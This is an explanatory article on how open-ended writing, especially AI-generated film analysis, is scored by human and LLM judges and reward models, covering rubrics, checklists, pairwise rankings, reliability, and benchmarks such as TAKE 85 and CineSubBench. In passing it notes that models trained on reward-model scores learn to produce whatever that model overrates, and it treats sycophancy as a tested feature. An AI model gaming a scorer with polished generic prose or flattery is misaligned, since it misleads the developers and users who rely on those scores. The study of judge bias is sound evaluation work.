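# Judging open-ended analytic writing: whether scores reward fluent generic prose over specific analysis

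## What is scored when there is no right answer

Open-ended writing, such as essays, stories, research summaries and film analyses, has no answer key. Teachers and examiners have always scored such writing by students. Much of the work now concerns large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers use the scores to compare models and to train new ones. A computer can mark arithmetic by comparing the output with the right number, but it can't mark prose this way. Commey (2026) points out in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that two sentences can differ in wording and carry the same information, and that what makes an answer good depends on the reader's purpose. A person or a model therefore has to judge the writing, and a recurring worry is that judges reward writing that sounds good over writing that says something definite about its subject.

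The breakfast sequence in Orson Welles's *Citizen Kane* (1941) makes the worry concrete. In a little over two minutes it shows the first marriage of Charles Foster Kane, a newspaper owner, going cold. Here is one invented answer to the request to analyse it:

> The sequence is a masterclass in visual storytelling. With remarkable economy, it traces the quiet erosion of a love that once seemed unshakeable, and every element of the craft serves that journey. The editing compresses time without ever losing its emotional thread, the music deepens the growing sense of distance, and the performances reveal everything that the characters cannot bring themselves to say. What emerges is a haunting portrait of intimacy giving way to silence, one that lingers long after the final image has faded.

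And here is another:

> The scene shows six breakfasts. At the first, the camera moves in while Kane plays the waiter and kisses Emily on the forehead. A blurred pan of about a second leads to each later breakfast, and the clothes change. Four times Emily's words continue across the pan, so her sleepy "Charles" at the first breakfast becomes the start of a complaint at the second. At the fifth, Kane interrupts her with "what I tell them to think!" After that, neither speaks. Both are reading newspapers, and the camera moves back to its starting distance.

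The masterclass answer says nothing false, but it is generic prose, meaning that its claims would fit many works or questions equally well. It could describe many other films about failing couples. The six-breakfasts answer consists almost entirely of specific claims, which each concern a particular detail of the work and which a reader can check against it. The masterclass answer is more fluent, meaning that it reads more smoothly, apart from what it says. A good critic's writing is both fluent and specific.

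The details in the six-breakfasts answer match the shot-by-shot transcript in *The technique of film editing* (1958). According to the book's commentary, Emily's words carry over each transition from breakfast to breakfast. In the transcript, they carry over only four of the five transitions, because the last one follows Kane's outburst and leads into silence. Anyone with the transcript can therefore show that this specific published claim is slightly wrong, but nobody could disprove a claim as vague as "the music deepens the growing sense of distance" that way.

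A judge who has never seen the film can assess each answer's grammar, the order of its points and whether its conclusion follows from them, and can notice that one answer has details and the other has none. But if the six-breakfasts answer included the false detail that Emily smashes a cup before the last pan, this judge couldn't catch it. Nor could the judge tell what is missing. Filmsite's online synopsis, *Citizen Kane (1941)*, identifies Emily's newspaper as the *Chronicle*, the rival of her husband's *Inquirer*. This is arguably the sharpest detail in the scene, and neither answer includes it. Neither mentions that the sequence is the memory of Kane's embittered friend Leland, although *The technique of film editing* uses this fact to defend the scene's near-caricature, since the audience sees the marriage through a distorting mind. A judge who knows the film might mark both answers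 down for these omissions. A judge who doesn't know it can grade only part of each answer, and that part includes all of its fluency.

### Who judges, and by what method

A judge is whoever or whatever assigns the score. An expert judge, such as a film scholar, knows the work or can go back to it, and can tell a revealing detail from a trivial one. Crowd workers, recruited online and paid by the task, are easier to find, but most will judge the essay without watching the film unless the study requires it. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a prompt with the task, the answer and usually some instructions, and returns a score or a choice. Its training data probably included plenty of writing about *Citizen Kane*, so it may recognise the waiter and the newspapers, but it has little besides the essay to go on when the film is obscure.

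A reward model also starts out as a language model. Its developers replace the text output with a single score for a response (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) and then use that score to train other models. The reward model gives no reasons for its scores, and the models trained on them learn to produce whatever it overrates.

Evaluation has moved from people to machines largely because machines cost less. Drawing on earlier studies, Commey roughly estimates that a thousand human evaluations cost $1,000 or more. Lukassen and colleagues report that five LLM judges from 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgements.

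Any of these judges can score in several ways. A holistic score is a single grade for the whole answer. It's quick to give, but it doesn't show why the answer earned it. A judge could give both *Kane* answers a 7, one for its prose and the other for its observations.

The usual attempt to fix this is a rubric, a set of written criteria that tell the judge what earns which score. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested how much rubrics help LLM judges. The judges scored summaries, conversations, stories and worked solutions, but no film essays, from 1 to 5 under three prompts. One prompt simply asked about quality, one named a criterion such as logicality, and one also described every score level. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, the correlation with human ratings (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) was 0.41 with the plain prompt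 and 0.47 with either of the others, so describing the score levels added almost nothing to naming the criterion. The full rubric helped more on stories, where it raised the correlation over the plain prompt from 0.23 to 0.32 in one collection and from 0.19 to 0.34 in the other. The models tested are long out of date, and current ones may well make better use of instructions.

The same experiment included a much cruder measure, perplexity, which captures how unpredictable a text is to a language model without prompting the model for a judgement. On criteria of presentation, including fluency, perplexity matched human ratings more closely (0.51) than the scores models gave when prompted (0.44). At least in that material, text that is predictable to a model is often text that people call well written. This doesn't show that predictable text is also good analysis, and the masterclass answer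 suggests how a text could be one without the other.

For a checklist score, someone who knows the subject lists claims that a good answer should contain, and the score is the share of them that the judge finds. For the breakfast scene, the list might include the six breakfasts, the words that carry across the camera pans, the rival newspapers and Leland's bias. The six-breakfasts answer would get two of those four and the masterclass answer none. The obvious weakness is that a good observation earns nothing if nobody put it on the list. Scoring answers against a prepared reference answer has the same weakness, though it applies less strictly.

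Checklist scores also depend on how accurately the judge reads. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Where a claim was missing, Zhu often inserted a decoy sentence that made a different claim about the same sub-topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained each claim. On the 180 answers that yielded usable verdicts, it missed only 0.1% of the claims that were present but credited 10.4% of those that were absent. If that rate applied evenly, an answer with nine of the ten claims would gain about 0.1 of a point and an answer with two would gain about 0.8, so the errors would favor answers with less content. The rate could be quite different for film essays, since these were short science answers with planted decoys.

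In a pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. People often agree more when they choose than when they grade, according to Commey, because choosing is the simpler task. To turn many such choices into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a positive strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

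P(judge prefers A to B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A program searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose judges prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons. The ratio of their strengths is then 60 to 40, or 1.5. If B beats C by the same margin, A's strength is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times C's, and the formula predicts that A beats C in 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, of comparisons, even if no judge compared them directly. Rankings often show strengths on the logarithmic scale used in chess, where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one and a 60% preference corresponds to a difference of about 70 points.

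"Strength" here means only the tendency to win. If judges favor polished answers, polish raises strength, so some public rankings adjust for features such as length and formatting.

### Steady scores and accurate scores

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same text agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. Grading essays by their weight would be extremely reliable but not valid, because weight doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

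Studies mostly report reliability with a few standard measures. Percent agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, two judges who each pass 90% of essays at random would agree 82% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Krippendorff's alpha extends this correction to larger groups of judges and to graded scales. Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, measures how similarly two judges order the same essays, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

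A reliability coefficient may depend more on the essays than on the judge. Zhu computed a common measure of internal consistency, which rises when the items on a checklist tend to rank the answers alike. It was 0.5223 for the LLM judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a value of 0.52 does not show that the judge was mediocre. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. This matters a lot for comparisons between AI models, because models of similar ability write essays of similar quality, and the coefficient will then be low whoever does the judging.

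A judge can be highly consistent and still have a systematic fault. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same general user questions and pairs of answers a second time. In another test, on maths and science questions, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so bias may not account for the whole drop. They also note that every item had a known better answer, and that where none exists, judgements may depend even more on tone and style.

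In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims and asked again. Some edits changed only the wording or layout, so a valid judge should keep its verdict. Others were small but changed how far the claim went, for instance from "may improve performance" to "substantially and consistently improves performance", so a valid judge should revise its verdict. Human annotators decided which group each edit belonged to. With the judges set to be about equally steady, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits to wording or layout, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits to how far the claim went. All seven judges were better at noticing that a claim now covered more cases than that it now sounded more certain.

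Chen and colleagues compare a judge whose scores never change to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is consistent but doesn't measure the temperature. In the *Kane* answer, the corresponding edit would change "four times" to "every time", a small change in wording that makes the claim false. The experiment dealt with overstated scientific claims, so its percentages don't apply to film essays, but its design would.

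Many studies check LLM judges against people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight LLM judges, uses accuracy, kappa and Spearman correlation to measure what it calls judgment validity. But agreement with labels is only as good a sign of validity as the labels themselves. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels in five public sets of comparisons from surface form alone. Their predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used collection of chatbot answers. Guessing gets about half of two-way choices right. Some of a judge's agreement with people could therefore come from surface features that both respond to, or that happen to go along with the better answers.

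### How a larger sample can strengthen a wrong result

Measurement theory splits the error in a score into a random part and a systematic part, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out for LLM judges. A simple model of an essay score has one term for each:

score = quality + bonus for polish + noise

A score combines the quality it should capture with noise and a bonus. The noise is random and comes from things like a tired judge, an awkward prompt, or a lucky essay, so it averages out to zero over many essays. The bonus is what the judge adds for fluent, finished-sounding prose beyond what the criteria allow, and it remains after averaging.

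In a made-up example scored out of 100, model A has a true quality of 70 and gets no bonus, while model B has a true quality of 66 and gets a bonus of 6. On average, A scores 70 and B scores 72, so the weaker model leads by 2 points when it should trail by 4.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 15 points per essay. With *n* essays per model, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 15 × √(2/*n*), or about 4.2 points at 25 essays and 1.1 at 400. We can use these standard errors to calculate how often a test of each size would rank B first.

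| Essays per model | Standard error of the difference | Chance that B comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.2 | 68% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 83% |
| 400 | 1.1 | 97% |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | over 99.9% |

With 25 essays per model, the result is inconclusive. A typical 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −6 to +10, which includes the true value of −4. With 400 essays per model, the interval runs from about −0.1 to +4.1. The true value is now well outside it, and B's lead looks nearly settled even though A is better. The extra essays made the estimate of the average score more precise, but the score measures the wrong quantity.

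Pairwise comparison doesn't avoid this. With the same numbers, a judge who always picks the higher-scoring of two essays would prefer A in about 57% of pairs without the bonus, but B in about 54% with it. The Bradley–Terry strengths would then put B first, and more comparisons would again reduce the uncertainty without correcting the order.

The damage comes from the difference between the models' bonuses. If the judge gave A and B the same 6 points, A would still lead by 4 and the ranking would be unaffected. If it gave B 3 points and A none, A's lead would shrink to 1 point. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case of this harm in a different setting, a study of a team of AI agents. The study was supposed to count false statements that the agents asserted, but the judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including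 an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. This mismatch was correlated with the condition being compared, so it biased the comparison, whereas unrelated errors would only have made it noisier. Three capable judges reproduced the fault under the original scoring rule, so using a better judge did not fix it.

Polish is often part of quality. A composition teacher has good reason to reward a smooth paragraph, and an analysis that nobody can follow is a bad analysis. In the model, whatever credit the criteria give to clear writing counts as quality, and only credit beyond that counts as bonus. The size of the bonus therefore depends on what the score is for, so two people with different purposes could look at the same grades and disagree about whether anything is wrong.

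The bonus for glossy prose could also be zero, or negative if the judge finds such prose irritating. A score of 72 could reflect 72 points of quality, or 66 points of quality and a bonus of 6, so a researcher can't work out the bonus from the scores alone. To measure it, the researcher has to change one feature of an answer, hold the rest as constant as possible, and see whether the score changes.

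## Film analysis graded as a whole and claim by claim

A researcher can also keep the answers the same and change the scoring method. If a judge grades the same film answers as wholes and then claim by claim, credit for merely general resemblance should raise the holistic score much more than the checklist score. *TAKE 85* (Shinozaki-Conefrey, Pascaud and colleagues, August 2026) reports both scores for ten AI models.

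The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, covers 398 short films totaling about 85 hours. Every film comes with the same 12 questions about what the director intended, for a total of 4,776. Three are broad and concern the overall, visual and audio intent. The other nine are specific and cover techniques, themes, narrative structure, lighting, color, shot composition, music, sound design and dialogue. The models answer each question in a paragraph, so their responses are closer to exam answers than to film essays.

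The models don't watch the films either. For each film, they receive 20 still frames, shot captions written by another model, a transcript of the dialogue, and text descriptions of the music and sound effects in three 30-second stretches. Each caption describes a single frame, so the models get little information about camera movement.

### Where the reference answers come from

The films come from Omeleto, a YouTube channel for short films, which publishes a hand-written note on each film's themes and techniques. Shinozaki-Conefrey and colleagues say the filmmakers wrote these notes. For each film, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, the note along with the frames, captions, transcript and audio descriptions, and it wrote all 12 reference answers at once. The ten tested models later received the same material without the note.

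The researchers combined several sources to get reference answers specific to each film, but they only partly succeeded. One sample film is about Thaddeus, a boy with a stutter who records songs on tape. The reference answer on color connects his blue clothes with school and social settings, his red shirt with the scenes where he records, and a teal bedsheet with his private creative world. But the reference answer on themes lists "adolescent vulnerability, creative problem-solving, and the universal desire for genuine human connection", which would fit many films about teenagers.

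Film experts then checked some of the reference answers by watching 87 of the 398 films in full. They marked an answer as incorrect if any part of it was false or had no support in the film, and they rejected three of 1,044 answers. Shinozaki-Conefrey and colleagues describe the question-answer pairs in general as expert-verified, but they report no expert check of the other 3,732. The experts also checked only whether an answer was true, so they could accept an answer about lighting even if they thought it missed the most important thing about the lighting or that another interpretation was better. Vague statements of theme are also hard to mark as false.

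### Two scores for the same answers

For the holistic score, an LLM judge compared each answer with the reference and graded from 1 to 5 how well it conveyed the same substance. The researchers told the judge to do this "independently of wording, structure, and level of detail", then rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 100. Ignoring the level of detail is reasonable if the aim is to avoid penalising short answers, but it also allows a high grade for an answer that has the reference's general idea and none of its particulars.

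For the checklist score, the researchers split each reference answer into separate claims and used the same list for all ten models. The judge decided for each claim whether the model's answer supported it.

An invented answer about Thaddeus shows how far the two scores can differ. Suppose a model writes that color reflects the boy's emotions and sets his private world apart from school. The reference answer might contain six claims: the palette is warm, blue and red dominate it, blue clothes go with social settings, the red shirt goes with the recording scenes, a teal bedsheet hangs behind the cassettes, and this backdrop separates his private world from the outside one. The model's answer supports at most the last claim, so it scores no more than 17 out of 100. A judge who ignores the level of detail could fairly grade it 3 or 4, which converts to 50 or 75 on the same 100-point scale.

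Shinozaki-Conefrey and colleagues do not name the judge model, stating only that they used the same judge and prompts for every model. This omission matters because language models tend to rate their own and similar models' text more highly, which is known as self-preference. If the judge was a Google model, Google's Gemini and Gemma models might have had an advantage. The paper also reports no human grades for the models' answers, so readers cannot tell which of the two scores is closer to what a person who knew the film would give.

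The averages for the nine specific questions are as follows. The third column converts the holistic score back to the original 1–5 scale.

| Model | Holistic score | Out of 5 | Checklist score | Holistic place | Checklist place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.1 | 3.3 | 18.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 45.9 | 2.8 | 11.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 39.5 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 3 | 3= |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 4 | 3= |
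| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 5 | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 34.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 7 | 6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 9 | 9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 24.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10 | 10 |

Every model's score falls by more than two thirds when the analysis is graded by checklist instead of as a whole, but the order hardly changes. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-9B tie on the checklist, Gemma 4 12B moves ahead of InternVL3.5-30B, and every other model keeps its place. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.98. The results are similar on the three broad questions, where Gemini 3.5 Flash leads with 62.0 as a whole and 17.7 on the checklist. The only changes in order are another tie and a swap between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 26B, which are 0.1 apart on the checklist.

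Both methods rank the same model first among the ten, but they give very different impressions of how good it is. The paper's abstract uses the holistic figure, 58 out of 100.

The stable order is only partly reassuring, because a bonus for general resemblance would not change it if all ten models received the bonus equally. Modest differences in the bonus could also leave the order unchanged, because the models differ enormously in ability, from small open models with four billion parameters to a commercial one from Google. Comparing models of nearly equal ability would be a harder test.

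The averages also hide some larger disagreements between the holistic and checklist scores. On shot composition, InternVL3.5-30B beat Qwen3.5-9B on the holistic score, 44.8 to 41.6, but scored about half as high on the checklist, 4.5 to 8.9. InternVL may have described composition in the right general terms while Qwen got more of the particulars right. The difference could also be partly noise, since the scores come without margins of error.

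### Does the holistic grade reward generic resemblance?

The holistic score of 58.1 and the checklist score of 18.1 measure different things, so the 40-point gap between them should not be read as credit for generic prose. A 50 on the holistic scale means a grade of 3, while a 50 on the checklist means that the judge found half of the reference's claims. An answer that has the central idea and one claim in five may well deserve a 3, which would give it 50 on the holistic scale and about 20 on the checklist. The gap would therefore exist even with a perfect judge.

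A low checklist score can also be unfair, because the reference is only one model's account of the film, and valid observations missing from it earn nothing. The references also draw on the filmmakers' notes, which the tested models never saw, so some of the claims may be impossible to recover. These problems probably explain part of the gap between 18 and 100, but the paper doesn't include enough information to work out how much.

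The best evidence against the suspicion that the judge simply pays for smooth writing comes from an experiment with missing inputs. Shinozaki-Conefrey and colleagues gave Gemma 4 26B every possible combination of the four kinds of material and scored the answers both ways. These are some of the results on the broad visual and audio questions:

| What the model received | Question | Holistic score | Checklist score |
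|---|---|---|---|
| Frames only | Audio intent | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Captions only | Audio intent | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Audio descriptions only | Visual intent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Audio descriptions only | Audio intent | 38.1 | 7.8 |
| Frames only | Visual intent | 36.3 | 2.6 |
| All four | Visual intent | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| All four | Audio intent | 43.2 | 11.0 |

A model given only still frames scored 0.2 out of 100 on its answers about sound. Even without audio, it could have written generic sentences, such as that the music deepens the emotional tension. If it actually wrote them, the score is strong evidence that the judge doesn't give decent grades to generic prose. But the paper doesn't show the answers, and the model may have just written that it had no audio. In that case, the judge never graded a fluent generic answer, and the score is little evidence of how it would grade one.

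The frames-only result on visual intent points in the other direction. Given only 20 stills, the model averaged a holistic score of 36.3, or about 2.5 out of 5, while the judge found only about one in 40 of the reference's claims in its answers. Given only the audio descriptions, the same model scored a similar 38.1 on audio intent but matched three times as many claims. The holistic scores could be this close despite the difference in matched claims because the judge gave credit for generic resemblance, or because the visual references contain more small details, and we can't tell which from these numbers.

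The checklist isn't a pure measure of specificity either, because a generic reference produces a checklist of generic claims, and a generic answer can do well on it. Gemini 3.5 Flash got its highest checklist score, 33.9, on themes, where the reference for the Thaddeus film is broad. Its holistic score on narrative structure was close to its score on themes, 65.8 against 70.1, but it got only 18.9 on the narrative structure checklist. Its lowest checklist scores were 8.4 on techniques and 6.4 on sound design. Among the specific questions, each of the ten models got its best checklist score on either themes or music. Music may be easier because Claude and the tested models worked from the same written descriptions of the music, including its emotional effect.

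A cleaner test would be to grade each answer against the reference for a different film, because any remaining credit would have to come from resemblance unrelated to the film. Shinozaki-Conefrey and colleagues had everything they needed for this test but don't report it. On the evidence they do report, the judge's holistic grading gives substantial credit to answers that contain few of the reference's details, as the researchers told it to do. It remains unclear whether the judge also rewards fluency itself.

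### A judge told to mark down generic answers

*CineSubBench* (Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei, 2026), by contrast, warns the judge about generic answers. The benchmark, from September 2026, contains the subtitles of 1,012 feature films, and the percentages in the paper are consistent with a test set of about 200 of them. Models read the subtitles of a whole film and write a plot of 45 to 80 words, a synopsis of 180 to 300 words and a key message of 8 to 25 words. Only the key message, a single moral or emotional takeaway, involves much interpretation, since the plot and synopsis retell the film.

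The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. It received the evaluated model's text and reference texts from film websites, but neither the film nor the subtitles. The researchers told it to identify the central characters, conflicts and events, then list each text's errors by severity and type, including "too vague" and "too generic", and then grade the text from 1 to 5. Under the instructions for plots, "a fluent but generic description does not receive a high score" if it leaves out what sets this particular story in motion or shifts its center.

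Averaged over subtitles in six languages, the grades were:

| Model | Plot | Synopsis | Key message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.16 | 3.34 | 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.10 | 3.40 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.91 | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 3.83 | 2.91 | 2.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.45 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.36 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.97 | 1.90 | 2.64 |
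| Mistral 4 119B | 2.80 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.21 | 1.67 | 2.20 |

All nine models scored higher on plots than on synopses, usually by 0.7 to 1.1 points. A short premise leaves little room for error, whereas a synopsis has to recount a long series of events. The judge marked 79.7% of the synopses as omitting a major event and 71.1% as inventing one, but found an invented event in only 27.0% of the plots.

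These percentages come from the judge's own tags, which no person checked. The omissions are partly due to the word limit, since the models had at most 300 words and the reference synopses average 1,448. The limit can't explain the inventions. But the judge had only the references to go on, so it could have tagged a real event as invented if the reference didn't mention it. That is less likely with references this long, and some of the inventions are easy to confirm. Gemini 3.8 Flash's synopsis of *About Last Night* (2014) has the main character, Danny, getting fired, but in the reference he quits. A vaguer synopsis, in which Danny "leaves his job behind", would have avoided the error.

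The judge did penalize fluent but false writing in at least one case. Llama 4 Scout's plot for *Carol* (2015) is readable, but in it Therese meets an older married man named Gray in a taxi and gets drawn into his marriage to Carol. In the film, Therese meets Carol in a department store and the romance is between the two women. The judge gave Llama 4 Scout's version a 1. However, the judge had a reference that directly contradicted that version, so this was an easier test than a vague answer with nothing false in it.

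Vagueness was most common in key messages. The judge tagged 58.2% of them as too generic, compared with 20.9% of plots and 7.7% of synopses that it tagged as too vague. For *Alpha* (2018), about an alliance between a prehistoric boy and a wolf, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote: "True strength grows through compassion, loyalty, and the courage to protect others." Hundreds of films could carry that message, but the researchers had asked for one general takeaway in no more than 25 words. Grades for key messages also differed least between models, with 0.9 points between the best and worst, compared with almost 2 points for plots.

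An LLM judge can therefore flag generic writing often when instructed to. Nayeem and colleagues didn't run the same judge without the warning, so we don't know how accurately it flags such writing or how much the warning changed the grades. An older experiment by Murugadoss and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the warning had much effect, because detailed descriptions of each score level added almost nothing to simply naming the criterion.

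Even an accurate grade may not measure how well a model understands a film from its subtitles, which is the benchmark's purpose. For 50 of the films, the researchers gave five models only the title and year. GPT-5.6 Sol's average grade over the three tasks rose by 0.07 points, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell by 0.02 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 0.04, all within the margin of error. Claude Haiku 4.5's and Llama 4 Scout's each fell by about 0.2 points. In a further test on 20 films, the researchers swapped the names of two central characters throughout the subtitles and references. GPT-5.6 Sol's grade fell by 0.48 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 0.35, which suggests that models rely partly on what they remember about a film, although unfamiliar combinations of names could also confuse them in other ways.

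The same difficulty would arise with essays about famous films. A model could fill an analysis of *Citizen Kane* with correct, specific claims learned from decades of criticism, and the score would reflect its memory at least as much as its ability to analyse. This matters a lot to someone who wants to know how the model would handle a film that nobody has written about, though it may not matter to most readers of the essay.

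### Agreement within one point

To check the grades given by GPT-5.6 Luna, Nayeem and colleagues had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, grade the texts that nine models had written about 50 films. The two judges' grades were within one point of each other in 98.4% of 1,350 cases. On a five-point scale, agreement within one point is a loose standard. Two judges who picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would meet it 78% of the time, and a judge who gave everything a 3 would be within one point of every grade except 1 and 5.

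The two *Citizen Kane* answers show what the standard lets through. Suppose a film scholar would give the generic masterclass answer a 2 and the specific six-breakfasts answer a 4, and that three LLM judges grade them as follows:

| | Masterclass answer | Six-breakfasts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film scholar | 2 | 4 |
| Judge A | 4 | 3 |
| Judge B | 5 | 4 |
| Judge C | 3 | 4 |

Two judges can score every answer within one point of each other and still share a mistake or disagree about which answer is better. Judges A and B are within one point on both answers, so their agreement is 100%. They also prefer the same answer, but by the scholar's standard it is the worse one. If both give extra credit for polish, comparing their scores with each other can't reveal it. Judges A and C are also within one point on both answers, but they disagree about which one is better.

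One point is also large compared with the differences the benchmark is supposed to detect. The top six models' average plot grades are all within 0.8 points of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 0.06 points on both plots and synopses, and each leads on one of them.

Nayeem and colleagues also report stricter measures of agreement. The two judges gave identical grades in 56.8% of all cases but only 43.4% of plot cases, where Claude Sonnet 5 was stricter by 0.44 points on average. The rank correlation over all cases was 0.815. This is decent evidence of reliability, although the nine models range from very weak to strong, and a wide range of quality raises such correlations. It is weak evidence of validity, because both judges had the same references and instructions, so an error in the references or instructions would affect both, and the researchers didn't compare either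 judge with human graders. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol also come from the same developer, so self-preference might explain some of Sol's grades.

### Human readers and one film scholar

Sands, Wang and colleagues, in *An evaluation of LLMs for generating movie reviews* (2025), had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.0 review six well-known films, including *Titanic* and *Nomadland*, from their subtitles and screenplays. Each model wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative review as each of five characters, such as a professional critic or an online troll. The researchers compared the results with user reviews from IMDb. They also surveyed people, asking them to judge the reviews' sentiment and to tell the machine-written reviews from the IMDb ones, which participants found difficult.

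That makes the machine reviews passable imitations of what ordinary users post, but not necessarily good analysis. A user review can be enthusiastic and typical but have almost no substance, and a machine review that resembles it would be the same. The survey therefore can't show whether readers prefer generic or specific writing about films.

The word counts in the same study are suggestive but mixed. Sands and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and "and" from the reviews, then listed the most frequent three-word sequences. GPT-4o's top sequences for *Titanic* included "hauntingly beautiful score" and "stands test time", which could describe many films. Two of the top four sequences in the film's user reviews consisted of its stars' names. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also used plenty of names, so the machine reviews weren't uniformly vague. Names are also a weak sign of specificity,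 since anyone can copy a cast list. The counts are tiny too, with GPT-4o using "hauntingly beautiful score" only three times.

There appears to be no published study in which film scholars score full-length essays by current models. The closest is a small exercise in *Are Multimodal LLMs Movie Buffs?* (Bretti, Mettes and van Noord, 2026). VideoLLaMA3 wrote a critical analysis of each of seven randomly chosen film clips, and a film scholar who teaches the subject reviewed the analyses like student assignments. VideoLLaMA3 is small, with seven billion parameters, but it worked from frames taken at regular intervals from each clip, while the models in the two benchmarks worked from text versions.

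The scholar found that the comments on setting and lighting were often correct but very generic, and that most of the more specific comments were wrong. In one clip, the model accurately described the cold blue light of an operating room. But it claimed that the scene opens on a close-up, when it opens on a full shot of the group, and it did not mention that the patient floats and the surgeons turn into aliens. For another clip, it explained well how the positions of two men express the power between them, but it also praised slow motion, which the scene does not use.

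A larger automated test in the same paper fits this pattern. Bretti and colleagues collected 321 clips with commentary by their directors, asked four small models to describe the core message and style of each clip, and had an LLM judge check the models' statements against the commentary. For Qwen2.5-VL, the judge found no support for 54.0% of the summary statements and 92.8% of the visual descriptions. The other three models also did worst on visual descriptions. The rates probably overstate the errors, since directors don't mention everything visible in a scene and some of the unsupported descriptions may have been true. It still makes sense that the models did worse on visual descriptions, because general statements are easier to get right. A judge who subtracts points for every unsupported claim would therefore reward these models for staying general.

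The exercise with the scholar is limited because it used one reader, seven clips and one weak model, and produced no numerical scores. Bretti and colleagues defend using a single reader, arguing that interpretation depends on expertise and not on averaging many opinions. That is a fair defence of the scholar's comments on those seven clips, but the exercise can't show how often scholars would agree with each other, or how they would judge a much stronger model whose specific claims are mostly true.

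## The test of vague answers against specific ones

The studies of film essays graded the models' answers as written, so a vague answer could also differ from a specific one in length, layout or accuracy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) controlled vagueness by having a language model write a vague and a specific version of the same answer. They then recorded which version people, reward models and LLM judges preferred. The answers responded to research questions, so the results apply to film essays only by analogy.

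Vagueness was one of five features in the experiment. The others were length, list formatting (which the researchers call "structure"), jargon, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The researchers define a vague answer as one that makes broad statements about many aspects of a subject instead of concrete statements that address the question. In one of their examples, on the health benefits of exercise, the vague version reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The specific version explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

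### Two rewrites of the same answer

Answers that differ in vagueness usually differ in other ways too, so comparing the average scores of vague and specific answers in a large scored set can mislead, though it would take less work. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about sentiment. Suppose the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos. A reward model that gives lower scores to texts with typos and ignores sentiment will still give the positive texts a higher average, so it will appear to reward positive sentiment. Similarly, a judge who likes tidy lists will seem to like vagueness if vague answers tend to come as lists.

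Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore used the rewriting method from *RATE*. For vagueness, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o answers a question, with no instruction except to be as helpful as possible.
2. GPT-4o rewrites that answer to be "more general and high-level". The new version should sound comprehensive by touching on many related aspects, without enough detail about any of them. This is the vague version.
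3. GPT-4o rewrites the vague version to be precise and concrete. If the vague version lists several aspects, GPT-4o goes deeper into the most relevant one and keeps the length roughly the same. This is the specific version.
4. The judge compares the vague version with the specific version. Nobody scores the original answer.

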